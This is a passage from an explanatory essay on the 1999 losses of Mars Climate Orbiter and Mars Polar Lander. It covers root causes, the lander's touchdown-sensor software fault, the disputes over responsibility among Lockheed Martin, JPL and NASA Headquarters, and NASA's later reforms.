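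The overview illustrates this with a blown fuse. Replacing the fuse deals with the proximate cause, and repairing the short circuit goes one step further. But if there was no money to maintain the wiring, other circuits may fail in the same way.

The root cause and whose work it concerns both depend on the rule chosen. The Mishap Board applied only the first rule in this table, and the other answers are inferences from the investigations' findings.

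| Rule | Likely root cause | Whose work it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| First controllable step, starting with the code | Programmers did not use metric units | Lockheed Martin's programmers |
| First controllable step, including earlier failures to act | Managers gave the programmers too little training and guidance | The programmers' managers |
| Most basic reason, whose correction would prevent related problems | Nobody treated the program as mission-critical | Lockheed Martin and JPL |
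| Continue to organisational factors | Several, including training, staffing, thin supervision and a tight budget | Lockheed Martin, JPL and NASA Headquarters |

Later accounts moved away from the board's label. The Young team called the wrong units the "direct cause" in March 2000. The 2009 safety case study from NASA called them the "proximate cause" and listed weak verification, unfamiliarity with the spacecraft and informal communication as underlying issues. (A disclaimer in the study warns that its findings do not necessarily represent the agency's.)

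The Mishap Board's first report did not list JPL's light supervision of Lockheed Martin even as a contributing cause. A recent investigation of Starliner, Boeing's astronaut capsule, shows how much NASA's practice has changed since then. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, the investigators named three root causes, starting with NASA's hands-off management of Boeing.

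A weakness of the newer rule is that investigators who must continue until they find an organisational factor will nearly always find one, because every project has limited money and imperfect training. It is also harder to prove that a larger budget would have saved the orbiter than to prove that the file was in the wrong units. The 2003 overview partly addresses this problem with a check on whether correcting a suspected cause would have prevented the failure. A proper end-to-end test of the small-forces program very probably would have prevented it, while adding another navigator might not have.

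Neither rule was meant to settle who deserved blame. The June 2000 procedure did not cover legal liability, and it barred managers from using a safety investigation to justify disciplinary action. A root cause in this sense is something to correct. The board's narrow answer in November 1999 had one clear advantage for that purpose, because it gave engineers something definite to check on Mars Polar Lander, which was 23 days from landing.

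## The second spacecraft, lost after the checks, December 1999

Mars Polar Lander was due at Mars on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after the orbiter disappeared. The two spacecraft shared a project, a budget and a contractor, so the lander was the first test of the remedies. JPL assigned many more people to the lander, and they dealt with a serious navigation problem, but it still vanished. Its software probably registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

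### Ten weeks of checks

NASA's Mishap Board had asked the project to verify that units were consistent throughout the lander's design and operation. It also asked for an audit of all data passing between the spacecraft's operators and JPL's navigators, to see whether the files met their interface specifications.

It is unclear how far the project carried out either check. JPL's account of the corrective work describes the teams it set up but gives no results for a units check or a specification audit. *Failure Analysis*, a column in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, concluded that the project had fixed the conversion, but qualified this with "As nearly as I can tell". The best evidence is indirect. Navigators closely re-examined the lander's thruster figures that autumn, and by then they would have been looking for a factor of 4.45.

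Other measures are better documented. On 10 November NASA announced a new senior manager for the work, daily telephone conferences, more antenna time for communicating with the lander, and independent reviews of its procedures. JPL also gathered more than 50 of its senior engineers into a Mission Safety and Success Team. The team drew up a fault tree of the ways the descent and landing could fail, then used design documents, test records and interviews to judge whether the project had done enough to prevent each failure.

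A separate "Red Team" tracked all the work and checked whether the project had properly dealt with each recommendation from the orbiter inquiries. It presented its final report on 23 November. The larger team's report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

### What the extra navigators found

The lander's thrusters, like the orbiter's, pushed it off course whenever they turned it. Stray light interfered with the camera it used to sight stars, so it had to turn away from its normal position every day to get a clear view, and each turn required more thruster firings.

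After the orbiter's loss, JPL added experienced navigators. They found that the lander's telemetry showed the effect of thruster firings less accurately than the navigation plan had assumed, according to *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of the JPL Special Review Board under John Casani. On 10 November they recalculated how far the lander might miss its aiming point, and their estimate for the long axis of the error rose from 10.7 to 19.3 kilometres.

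In October the Mishap Board had found the team still confused about whether it needed a fifth course correction. This time the team made one, 6.5 hours before the lander reached the atmosphere. To avoid a last-minute design mistake, engineers had prepared a set of manoeuvres in advance, and they sent the one closest to what they needed. These manoeuvres could only move the landing point along the direction of flight, so when the navigators saw the lander drifting to one side in the last days, they had no prepared way to correct it.

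The lander drifted only slightly off course. It met the atmosphere at an angle of 13.10 degrees, against a target of 13.25 and an allowed error of 0.94, and was heading for a point about 8 kilometres to one side of the planned one. The JPL Special Review Board thought that the original navigation staff would probably not have achieved this accuracy if they had followed the old plan while also guiding the orbiter through aerobraking. The navigation remedies therefore seem to have worked.

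The checks may also have helped with the landing engines. The Mishap Board had warned that the engines might be too cold to start properly, and the project dealt with an error in their heating before the spacecraft arrived.

### A landing signal at 1,500 metres

At 12:02 p.m. in California, the lander turned to face the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and its signal stopped as planned. It was due to land 12 minutes later and to start transmitting 24 minutes after that. No signal came, and the flight team kept trying to make contact into the new year.

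The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read the sensors 100 times a second, and two "contact" readings in a row from one leg counted as a landing. The software could not act on the result until the radar showed a height of 40 metres.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement could trigger a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. The table follows one leg through the descent. Its last column includes a line of code that clears the stored result before each new reading, which engineers later added for the next lander.

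| Stage | Sensor reads | Stored result on the lander | Stored result with the added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | No landing | No landing |
| Legs unfold | Contact, briefly | Landing | Landing, briefly |
| Next minute of descent | No contact | Landing | No landing |
| 40 metres | No contact | Landing, so the engines stop | No landing, so the engines keep firing |

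At 40 metres, the software checked for faulty sensors by rejecting any that were reading "contact". The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check, but the old result stayed in memory.

Whether a false signal would register depended on how long it lasted. With readings 10 milliseconds apart, a signal shorter than that could never produce two in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those limits, if the timing is random:

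chance of two readings = (duration − 10 milliseconds) ÷ 10 milliseconds

A 12-millisecond signal, for example, would register one time in five. After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of the next lander twice in a chamber that simulated Martian conditions. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds on the first run and 16, 12 and 25 on the second. A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, and each run produced one long enough to do so whatever the timing.

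At 40 metres the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so without engines its speed at the ground would have been:

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

That is about 50 miles an hour. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second.

### The missing sentence

Lockheed Martin's engineers had a rule that should have prevented this. Their requirements for the whole lander, which they revised in September 1996, required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander reached the atmosphere, because sudden changes in a computer's workload had caused trouble on earlier missions. In the next sentence, the engineers stated that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height the project later raised to 40 meters.

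Programmers worked from a more detailed document, the Software Requirements Specification, which included all of the touchdown requirements except that sentence. The JPL Special Review Board thought the omission might explain why the designers saw no need to clear the stored result at 40 metres. Unit tests checked the software against this specification, and the missing rule was not on the list for system testing either, so nobody tested it.

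Copying the sentence might not have been enough, because it did not mention false signals. The program did wait until 40 metres before acting on a landing signal, so a programmer could have read the sentence and reasonably believed that the code obeyed it. A few words about the legs triggering the sensors would have made the danger much clearer.

This also explains an apparent conflict between the two inquiries. JPL's board wrote that the software was required to ignore the false signals, while NASA's Young team wrote that there was no software requirement to clear them. A vague requirement existed for the lander as a whole, but it was missing from the document the programmers used.

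Some engineers saw the false signals well before launch, in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997, but nobody recognised their importance. Two weeks later the programmers reviewed the touchdown code with colleagues, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The board suggested the mechanical engineers may not have passed on their results in time. It also thought a systems engineer who did hear of them might have assumed the 40-metre rule solved the problem.

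### The test with miswired sensors

On 4 June 1998, seven months before launch, engineers unfolded the legs on the assembled lander with the touchdown software running. This test could have exposed the fault, but the sensors sent no signals. When technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, the software did not detect that either.

The cause was a mistake in the wiring drawing. The technicians rewired the sensors and pushed on the footpads again. This time the software registered a landing, but the technicians did not unfold the legs a second time.

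The board does not give a reason for not repeating the leg-unfolding test. The second push had shown that the sensors, wiring and software now worked together, so the problem probably looked solved. But a steady push on a footpad produces a real contact signal, which the software handled correctly. Only unfolding the legs would have produced the brief false signal. The development team was also working very long hours, which probably discouraged them from repeating a test that seemed unnecessary.

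Another test may have added to the false confidence. Engineers had simulated a sensor stuck on "contact", which the software correctly ignored, but they never simulated a signal that came and went.

### What the fault tree missed

The 50 engineers who examined the lander in the autumn of 1999 considered this failure. Their fault tree included a touchdown sensor triggering too early. Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software, and according to JPL, the team had no concerns after hearing this.

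Lockheed Martin's engineers did not know about the fault, so they could only tell the reviewers what they meant the software to do. To find the fault, the reviewers would have had to trace the code line by line or feed it a brief false signal. An engineer eventually sent such a signal by accident while testing the next lander. He pressed a button to simulate touchdown, let go when he realized it was too early, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway. Lockheed Martin had prepared a presentation on the fault by 28 January 2000, eight weeks after the loss.

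Fault-tree analysis could have revealed a second fault before the lander was lost. If the lander's radio receiver failed during the descent, its software was supposed to switch to a backup after a period without commands. But the software would not start timing that period until it had received a command on the ground, which was impossible with a failed receiver. Engineers found the fault after the loss, when a fault-tree analysis led them to examine the code and prepare descriptions of it for outside reviewers. Earlier tests had missed it because the testers always sent the simulated lander a command after it landed.

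The 50 engineers don't deserve too much blame, since they had only a few weeks to cover every stage of the landing. Still, they knew that the orbiter had been lost because of an error in ground software that its builders had believed to be correct. A description from the builders was therefore weak evidence for ruling out a failure that would certainly destroy the lander. Finding the fault in time might have saved the mission, though sending new software to a spacecraft shortly before landing is also risky.

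### How certain the cause is

The lander sent no data during its descent. To save money, the project had decided to fund only what directly contributed to the landing, and senior managers at JPL and NASA Headquarters agreed. JPL's board called the decision defensible for one project but indefensible for a programme that planned more Mars landings.

As a result, nobody knows whether the lander got as far as firing its landing engines. The Young team concluded that if it did, a premature shutdown was "almost certain". The tests strongly support this, but they can't show that everything earlier in the descent went well.

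The board listed seven plausible causes, including the shutdown. Among the others, it estimated about a 1 percent chance that the parachute came down on the lander, and at most about a 1 percent chance that a micrometeoroid had fatally damaged the heat shield. The lander could also have come down in a crater with some dangerously steep slopes, which covered 5 to 10 percent of the landing area. A loss of control during the descent is harder to dismiss, and the board gave no such figure for it.

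Two small probes, called Deep Space 2, travelled with the lander and disappeared on the same day. They were to separate before the descent and hit the ground on their own, so an engine shutdown on the lander can't explain their loss. If the lander had failed to separate from the stage that carried all three to Mars, that one fault would explain all three losses. The board studied this possibility intensively and thought it unlikely. It found several ways the probes could have failed by themselves, and they had never gone through a full impact test.

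Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, called the evidence for the shutdown compelling but said that the board could not rule out other causes. That seems right, because the software fault is beyond doubt but its role in the loss is only very probable. Investigators had stronger evidence about the orbiter's loss because they had the faulty file and months of tracking data.

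### Two ways to fail a specification

If the shutdown did destroy the lander, both spacecraft failed because software did not do what the mission needed. The requirements went wrong at different points:

| | Mars Climate Orbiter | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Report impulse in newton-seconds | Ignore the touchdown sensors above 40 metres |
| Where it appeared | In the interface specification for the file | In the requirements for the whole lander, but not in the software specification |
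| Did the program meet its own specification? | No | Apparently yes |
| Test that could have exposed the error | End-to-end test, apparently never done | Leg test, done once with miswired sensors |

An audit that compared the orbiter's file with its specification would have found the error. The same kind of audit would probably have passed the lander's touchdown software, because its specification was incomplete. To catch the omission, someone had to trace each requirement for the whole spacecraft down to the code and to a test.

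Besides the audit, the Mishap Board had asked the lander project for something similar, a "system verification matrix" listing every project requirement and how the team had verified it. It is unclear whether the project completed one. A thorough matrix would have shown that no test had verified the 40-metre rule.

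## The argument over responsibility since 1999

On 30 September 1999, the day JPL announced the mix-up of units, officials at NASA and JPL mostly blamed their own organisations. Edward Weiler, who ran NASA's Office of Space Science, said NASA's checks should have caught the error. In the announcement, JPL's director, Edward Stone, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". Thomas Gavin, also of JPL, told the Los Angeles Times that the failure to detect the error in flight had caused the loss.

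Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, went further and told the newspaper, "This was not a failure of Lockheed Martin." That is hard to defend, since the company had supplied the faulty program. But Pilcher was also dealing with suspicions about the company's other work. Earlier that month an independent review had linked a series of space failures to cost-cutting, mismanagement and poor quality control at Lockheed Martin, which had built several of the rockets. Pilcher said NASA saw no connection between those problems and the loss of the orbiter.

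Noel Hinners, Lockheed Martin's vice-president for flight systems, confirmed that his company had sent English units. He added, "The normal thing is to use metric and to specify that," which left open whether anyone had specified it. The newspaper reported that it was unclear whether the contract named a system of measurement, and that Lockheed Martin would face financial penalties if a review board formally found it at fault. The interface specification, which required metric units, later settled the question. Hinners had already partly answered it by saying that all data exchanges for Mars Global Surveyor were metric. The orbiter's specification came from that mission.

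None of these statements dealt with the budget, which was at the centre of the argument six months later.

### Lockheed Martin and the broken specification

The case against Lockheed Martin is that a written requirement called for newton-seconds, but the company delivered a program that gave its results in pound-seconds. Its own testers had passed the program.

NASA's Young team added that Lockheed Martin had missed its staffing targets early in the project. This tightened an already difficult schedule, which led to inadequate analysis and testing. The company's low bid had also contributed to the shortage of money.

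Hinners's slides for a later talk on the episode, NASA's *History, Hopes and Hallucinations* (2013), are unusually frank about Lockheed Martin's bid. The company had already lost one Mars proposal, MESUR. The Mars Surveyor programme offered a chance at five missions and ten spacecraft, so the company "proposed aggressively" and cut its costs. Hinners wrote that it "Won (?)" the competition. He had been one of the executives in charge, so he had little to gain from admitting this.

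The Young team also criticized Lockheed Martin for not reporting risks. The company worked well with JPL from day to day, but according to NASA's summary of the team's findings, its senior managers "did not formally identify risk or deviations from acceptable practice". This criticism bears less directly on the loss of the orbiter than it may seem to, because Lockheed Martin did not know about the wrong units and so could not have reported them. It could have reported that inexperienced programmers were working without enough guidance, or that nobody had tested the ground software from end to end, and such a warning might have led somebody to look for errors. The team recommended that contractors' responsibilities include formal notice of such risks, which suggests that the existing arrangement had not made the duty clear.

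Lockheed Martin's best reply is that every spacecraft project makes mistakes and that JPL, its customer, had taken on the job of catching them. JPL was responsible for system engineering and had the navigation software that an end-to-end test required. Thomas Young came close to this view when he told Congress that the problem was not the mistake but the failure to discover it, according to the American Institute of Physics report *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Mars Missions* (2000).

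The reply explains why JPL was also at fault, but it does not clear Lockheed Martin. A builder who uses the wrong bolts has broken the contract even if the inspector misses them. Lockheed Martin also had its own chance to catch the error, since it tested the program before JPL used it.

### JPL and "Who's in charge?"

NASA's Mishap Board was much harder on JPL's management in its second report, published on 13 March 2000, than in its first. The board wrote that the question "Who's in charge?" came up repeatedly in its interviews. JPL had kept navigation, system engineering and project management, but the board could not get a firm answer about who was managing the mission.

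NASA's board also found that, until after the orbiter's loss, there was "little or no ownership" of the orbiter and lander among the permanent JPL departments that employed the laboratory's specialists. The board wanted the line managers who ran these departments to be accountable for every mission at their centre. They would have to get the right people into reviews and make sure that someone answered the reviewers' questions.

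The board was blunter about the project, saying that the Mars programme had agreed to large cuts in money and staff and then failed to bring in enough discipline to make up for them. It judged that these failures of process and leadership added enough risk to cause the loss.

JPL's worst failure was probably its handling of the discrepancy that the navigators noticed in April 1999. John Casani, who had led JPL's internal inquiry, gave Congress a new detail about this a year later. SpaceRef's *NASA Advisors Explain Mars Mission Failures to a Concerned Congress* summarises his testimony that JPL and Lockheed Martin had exchanged emails noting that "one of the dimensions" of the orbiter's trajectory was off. Nobody grasped the size of the problem or its cause. The wording is vague, but if the summary is right, Lockheed Martin's team in Denver also had a hint that something was wrong. That weakens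 any suggestion that the navigators kept their concern to themselves.

Stone defended the laboratory in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*. He said he had not suspected a problem, and that reviews throughout the programme "basically supported that we were meeting the challenge". This is a weak defence, because a director who relies on reviews is also responsible for their quality. JPL had let the flight system manager chair the subsystem reviews, so favourable results did not show much.

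Headquarters' demands gave JPL a better excuse. NASA's Administrator, Daniel Goldin, had told JPL's engineers in 1992 to take risks and not to fear failure. In a speech at the laboratory in March 2000, he recalled promising them that authority and responsibility "would belong totally to you". In practice JPL had authority over its methods but felt it had none over the cost, the launch date or the rocket, so a manager there could be responsible for the whole project without having the means to do it properly.

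This only partly excuses JPL. It helps explain the small navigation team and the thin supervision of Lockheed Martin, but not why nobody filed an anomaly report, which would have cost almost nothing, or why JPL did not object to the cuts. Hinners's slides offer one reason JPL did not object. He wrote that Stone had committed JPL to Headquarters' budget and was competing with APL, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. Hinners was not a neutral witness, because he worked for the contractor and was describing his former customer, but the Young team also found that JPL was afraid of losing business.

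### Headquarters and the fixed budget

The Young team blamed a misunderstanding between NASA Headquarters and JPL. JPL took Headquarters' limits as orders, and Headquarters took JPL's enthusiasm as agreement. The team did not blame Headquarters for setting objectives and limits, which it considered a proper part of Headquarters' job. It concluded that the misunderstanding had contributed directly to the project's inadequate margins, and that the margins had contributed to the loss of both spacecraft. It called inadequate funding the "dominant" problem of Mars '98.

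When the report came out, Weiler largely agreed. He told reporters that the missions would probably have worked if NASA had been "a little less cheap". In September he had blamed the loss on failed checks, but he now accepted that Headquarters had helped cause those failures.

Headquarters has a partial defense, because it can't solve a problem nobody reports. But the Young team also found Headquarters unreceptive to bad news, and people stop reporting problems when they expect no help.

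A second reply is that a shortage of money could not have caused a mix-up over units. Representative Green asked Casani about this at the House Science Committee's hearing on 12 April 2000, and Casani answered that too few people had been cross-checking the work. That seems about right for the orbiter. More money would not have stopped a programmer from deleting a conversion factor, but it could have paid for another person to check the work, who might have caught the error.

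The hearing also exposed a gap in the investigations. The committee's chairman, James Sensenbrenner, pointed out that NASA had required every programme to have a risk management plan since 3 April 1998, eight months before the orbiter's launch. Casani replied that the lander project had not managed risk in the "classical sense" but had handled it as part of general management. Sensenbrenner then asked whether either man's team had interviewed anyone from Headquarters' Office of Safety and Mission Assurance. Neither had, and according to SpaceRef, they had wanted to talk to people who worked directly on the project. The Young team did hold reviews at Headquarters, but it apparently never asked the safety office why nobody had enforced the rule.

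Congress also helped set NASA's budget, but the House Science Committee suggested that NASA's own requests had shortchanged the missions. In a statement before the hearing, it noted that Congress had given NASA more than it requested in four of the previous six years, and more for space science in five of the six. AIP's *Second Science Committee Hearing on NASA’s Mars Failures* (2000) pointed out that Congress and the White House had together been cutting NASA's budget and telling Goldin to do more with less. Both accounts can be true, because if NASA's requests were shrinking, Congress could give it slightly more than it requested and still cut its budget. Goldin put the total reduction since 1993 at 5 percent before inflation.

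### Goldin takes the blame

Goldin accepted responsibility several times in the spring of 2000, though for slightly different things. On 15 March he told a House appropriations subcommittee that he was at fault for not setting parameters for Faster, Better, Cheaper and for not explaining what he meant by failure. Nextgov's *NASA defends failures* (2000) also quotes him as saying "Good people were violating good common sense," which puts part of the blame back on the people who carried out the policy.

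Two weeks later, at JPL, Goldin was more generous to the Mars '98 team. He said that it "need not apologize to anyone" because it had not failed alone. He accepted the responsibility as the head of NASA, saying that he had "pushed too hard" and stretched the system too thin, and that this "may have made failure inevitable".

This was an unusual statement from the head of an agency, and it fits the Young team's finding that NASA had never defined the policy. But Goldin resisted the conclusion that the project had needed much more money. On 20 June he told the House Science Committee that a few missions might have needed extra funds, but that money was "not the magic ingredient", and he refused to ask for a larger budget. This is hard to reconcile with the Young team's view that funding was the main problem.

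He also defended the failure rate, saying at JPL that he had expected two or three setbacks in every ten missions and that NASA was still roughly within that range. By his count, the agency had launched 146 payloads worth $18 billion since 1992 and lost about half a billion dollars' worth, or less than 3 percent. The figures support flying many cheap missions, but they don't justify this loss, because the orbiter did not fail while trying something new. Young told reporters that the mistakes came in familiar work that "we know how to do" and that is normally done well.

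Many years later Goldin gave a similar account to the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *A Very Public Failure*. He said he had pushed the limits because he "wanted to save more money and more time", but that the failures were "okay" because NASA had spent hundreds of millions of dollars instead of billions.

Members of Congress wanted someone more specific to blame. In his opening statement at the April hearing, Sensenbrenner asked who was managing the missions, much as the Mishap Board had. Representative Gutknecht later asked whether the inquiries had identified anyone as responsible. Young said that his team "did not try and establish a hierarchy of blame" and had found miscommunication between all three organisations. Gutknecht replied that this sounded like a problem of management leadership, and both witnesses agreed.

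Both witnesses had ties to the organisations they were judging. The House Science Committee's *Hearing on Young Report That Looked Into NASA’s Recent Mars Mission Failures* (2000) listed Young as a retired executive vice-president of Lockheed Martin and Casani as retired from JPL. Young had also held senior posts at NASA. The Los Angeles Times called his team "evenhanded in apportioning blame", which was also the most comfortable result for someone with his career. Still, there is no obvious sign that the team protected anyone. It published specific, damaging findings about all three organisations and said plainly that Lockheed Martin had supplied the wrong units.

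Two witnesses at the June hearing, Alan Binder and Pedro Rustan, thought that the inquiries were drawing the wrong lesson. Binder had led the science on Lunar Prospector, a cheap and successful Moon mission, and Rustan had managed the Clementine spacecraft. They opposed more money and oversight, and wanted a single experienced person in charge from the first plans to the end of the flight. A manager with that authority might well have made sure that someone dealt with the April discrepancy. Their objection to more oversight fits the orbiter less well, because the project had hardly suffered from too much of it.

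### Fees, contracts and careers

Lockheed Martin lost its fee. Its contract was cost-reimbursable, so JPL paid the company's costs and could add a fee for good performance. The contract began at $75 million to $85 million and grew to $122 million after changes related to risk management. Lockheed Martin could have earned at most $12 million to $13 million in fees, or about 10 percent of the final value. Casani explained these figures at the April hearing, and SpaceRef appears to be the only source for them.

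Lockheed Martin had already put $9 million to $10 million of this possible fee into the project to help with costs, which left about $2 million. It returned that too after the failures. Casani said the company "has not earned a penny" on the project.

The question was about the lander's contract, but JPL had announced one contract for both spacecraft, estimated at $92.2 million. Subtracting the maximum fee from that gives about $80 million, so Casani's starting figure may have left out the fee. SpaceRef's summary also gets another detail of the hearing wrong, or at least muddled. It describes engineers repeating the lander's leg test after fixing the wiring, but they did not repeat it.

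The fee may have been a weaker incentive than it looked in 1995. If Lockheed Martin could not recover the money it had already invested even if the mission succeeded, only about $2 million still depended on success at Mars, less than 2 percent of the contract's value. If a successful mission would have repaid the investment, the full amount of about $12 million depended on it. The summary does not make clear which was true.

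Lockheed Martin lost the fee because it had agreed at the outset to give up its award fees if either spacecraft failed. There seems to be no public record of any further penalty or punitive change to the contract. The company also kept working on Mars missions. Hinners's slides end with Mars Odyssey and Phoenix, two successful later spacecraft that the company built, under the heading "When You Do It Right".

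It is unclear whether the two Mars losses had any financial consequences for JPL. NASA paid Caltech an annual award fee for running the laboratory, but no public record seems to show whether the losses reduced it. NASA's *Evaluating, Approving, and Authorizing Award Fee on Prime Contract for JPL Operations* (2000) assigned the award-fee process to Weiler's own Office of Space Science.

There appears to be no record that NASA, JPL or Lockheed Martin disciplined anyone. In October 2000 the journalist Keith Cowing wrote in *A Year of Mars News* that NASA had been "quick to avoid setting blame on individuals" (Cowing, 2000). The agency's rules from June 2000 barred managers from using a safety investigation to justify disciplinary action, and Goldin had promised JPL's staff that nobody would suffer for telling the truth.

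Senior people kept their positions or moved up. *Goldin rallies JPL troops* (Whalen, 2000), an article in the laboratory's newspaper, reports that JPL put Gavin in charge of a new directorate for building its deep-space missions. Hinners's slides show that he, Goldin and Stone stayed in their posts until 2001, at least a year after the losses.

A good argument for this leniency is that investigators depend on engineers who will admit mistakes, and punishing a programmer for an unmarked conversion factor would have taught the others to keep quiet. The argument is weaker for senior managers, whose decisions were mostly documented already.

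### Later readings of the loss

The space journalist James Oberg changed his emphasis over the years. In December 1999 he wrote that JPL had never specified the units. Two months later, in *NASA's Not Shining Moments* (Oberg 2000), he attributed the loss to "navigation judgment errors". In a later Space Review article, *The dark side of space disaster theories*, he blamed a series of management flaws, above all the managers' demand that navigators prove the orbiter was off course before anyone would act.

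His argument about management broadly agrees with the official findings, but several of his details do not. He wrote that the wrong units threw the figures off "by a factor of about three", but the Mishap Board's factor was 4.45. He may have been thinking of the conversion between metres and feet, which is closer to three. A factor of three would have left out two thirds of each push, not 78 percent. He also overstated how far too low the orbiter arrived. He described the desaturation file as a reference table of expected disturbances, but the small-forces program calculated the figures from data about each firing.

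Oberg also accused NASA of dishonesty for blaming a human mistake immediately after the loss. He is wrong about Weiler and Pilcher, who both said within a week that the failure to catch the mistake mattered more than the mistake itself. He then linked the same attitude to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. He may be right about NASA's culture, but the orbiter's loss is weak evidence for that.

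Leveson, the MIT engineer, focused less on who was at fault than on why the same weaknesses kept appearing. She compared five spacecraft accidents, including both Mars losses, and found that in each one the partners had divided the work without anyone fully understanding what all the groups were doing. On Mars '98 and the Titan rocket programme, managers had moved from oversight to insight mainly by cutting people and budgets, without making sure that someone was still responsible for each critical task.

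She also questioned the criticism of people who used email instead of anomaly reports. When people do not use a formal procedure, she wrote, there is usually a reason, such as a system that takes too much effort to use. The accident reports did not give the reason, and she thought the investigators had perhaps not looked into it. In her view, reporting a problem formally should take little more work than adding a name to an email. Her argument makes the navigators' behaviour easier to understand and shifts some of the responsibility to whoever ran the reporting system.

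Leveson argues that in most software-related accidents the components work as specified and the danger comes from how they interact. That describes Mars Polar Lander well, but it fits the orbiter less well, because the orbiter's loss began with the small-forces program failing to meet its specification. Her analysis is much better at explaining why the error went uncorrected.

A third reading comes from management research. In *Why projects fail?*, Sauser, Reilly and Shenhar (2009) used the orbiter to illustrate contingency theory, the idea that no single way of managing suits every project. A repeat of a familiar design, for example, can need less checking than a new one. They argue that projects often fail because managers choose the wrong approach for the type of project, but that investigators concentrate on the technical causes.

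The idea fits the orbiter. Its managers and navigators treated it as very similar to Mars Global Surveyor, but it had one solar wing instead of two, different thrusters and a separate team to fly it. Parts of the project were routine and others were new, and the new parts needed more attention than they got. The criticism of investigators is less convincing. It applies to the Mishap Board's first report, but by March 2000 both the board and the Young team had focused their findings on management.

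### Four duties

Even if everyone from the programmers to the Administrator contributed to the loss, it is possible to ask who had each job and whether doing it would have saved the orbiter. Goldin's remark that "the system failed them" may suggest that nobody in particular was responsible, but a system is made up of people with jobs to do. The investigations did not divide responsibility by job, but most of these questions can be answered from their findings.

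| Duty | Who held it | Would fulfilling it have saved the orbiter? |
|---|---|---|
| Conform: write the file in newton-seconds | Lockheed Martin | Almost certainly |
| Verify: check that the file met the specification | Lockheed Martin for its program, JPL for the ground system as a whole | Very probably |
| Act on evidence: find out why the firings looked wrong | JPL's navigators and operations managers, with help from Lockheed Martin's spacecraft team | Very probably, if done before mid-September 1999 |
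| Provide means: supply enough money, people and authority | NASA Headquarters and the managers of JPL and Lockheed Martin | Possibly |

The orbiter reached Mars on a fatal path only because people failed to follow the specification, failed to check that it had been followed and failed to act on evidence of the error. Doing any one of these would probably have prevented the loss. A party therefore does not become less responsible because others are responsible too. Lockheed Martin remains responsible for breaching the specification, and JPL for ignoring the signs of the error.

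The duty to conform to the specification belonged to Lockheed Martin as a company more than to the programmer who removed the conversion. New programmers will miss things, and the company's managers had given theirs too little training and nobody experienced to ask. With the right units, the navigators would still have had an unfamiliar spacecraft and too many thruster firings to model, but only very large errors would have used up a margin of 146 kilometres.

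Shared responsibility did the most harm in verification. Lockheed Martin tested the program against hand calculations that contained the same mistake, and JPL accepted the files without fully testing the chain. Each organisation could assume that the other had checked the part it could not see. But either could have found the error without much help, Lockheed Martin by checking its units against the specification and JPL by recalculating one firing of known size.

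The evidence was available from April. After the loss, the navigators consulted the engineers who knew the thrusters and found the cause two days later. If they had consulted them in the spring, they would have had months to correct the spacecraft's path. Even in the last week, without knowing the cause, the team could have used the fifth correction to raise the path.

JPL bears most of the responsibility here, because it ran the navigation and managed the flight. Lockheed Martin's spacecraft team shares some of it. The Mishap Board found that neither team fully understood how the attitude control system affected navigation, and that either might have exposed the discrepancies by filing an anomaly report. Within JPL, the navigators are easier to defend than their managers, because they noticed the problem and raised it, though badly, while the managers had not made sure that anyone would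 pursue it. This failure is the most serious of the four because the people involved had months of warning and the authority to investigate, and the programmers had neither.

When a post is left empty, its duties pass to whoever should have appointed someone to it. JPL's managers were therefore responsible for some duties that seem to have belonged to nobody, such as following up anomaly reports, which would have been the mission assurance manager's job if the operations project had appointed one.

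The effect of more money and staff is the hardest to judge, because they could have saved the orbiter only by helping someone meet requirements, verify the work or act on problems. When JPL added experienced navigators to the Mars Polar Lander project in the autumn of 1999, they soon found errors in its navigation plan, so a larger team might well have saved the orbiter. But more than 50 senior engineers examined the lander's descent and missed the fault that probably destroyed it.

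Headquarters was responsible for a budget that made careful work difficult, and for receiving bad news poorly. Lockheed Martin's managers offered to do the work for too little money. JPL's managers accepted the terms and also left the operations project without a systems engineer or a mission assurance manager, two of the cheapest safeguards available.

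## What NASA changed after 2000

In May 2000, two months after the main inquiries into the 1999 losses reported, NASA cancelled its next Mars lander. Lockheed Martin had nearly finished building it for launch in 2001, to almost the same design as Mars Polar Lander. Cowing thought this similarity was the main reason for the cancellation, although NASA never said so explicitly. The company put the spacecraft into storage, and NASA later flew it as Phoenix, which landed on Mars in May 2008. The orbiter planned for 2001 went ahead under the name Mars Odyssey.

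### A slower programme with more money

NASA announced a new plan for Mars on 26 October 2000. Scott Hubbard, who directed the Mars programme at NASA Headquarters, said that it now had clear lines of responsibility and accountability, though he was describing his own work. The Young team had found that JPL had no single contact in Washington for Mars, and Hubbard's post seemed to fix that fault.

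Hubbard also said that NASA would space its missions four years apart, so that it could learn from one in time to change the next. He presumably meant missions of the same kind, because the plan still had a launch about every two years, with orbiters in 2001 and 2005 and rovers in 2003 and 2007. Under the old schedule, Lockheed Martin had built most of the 2001 lander before anyone knew whether the design could land.

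The budget changed the most. In the 1990s NASA had limited the Mars programme to about $100 million a year, and the new plan forecast $400 million to $450 million a year. The two rovers planned for 2003 were expected to cost about $300 million each, nearly as much as the whole Mars '98 programme. The increase addressed the Young team's main criticism, though much of the money went to larger and more capable spacecraft rather than more checking.

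### Steering Mars Odyssey

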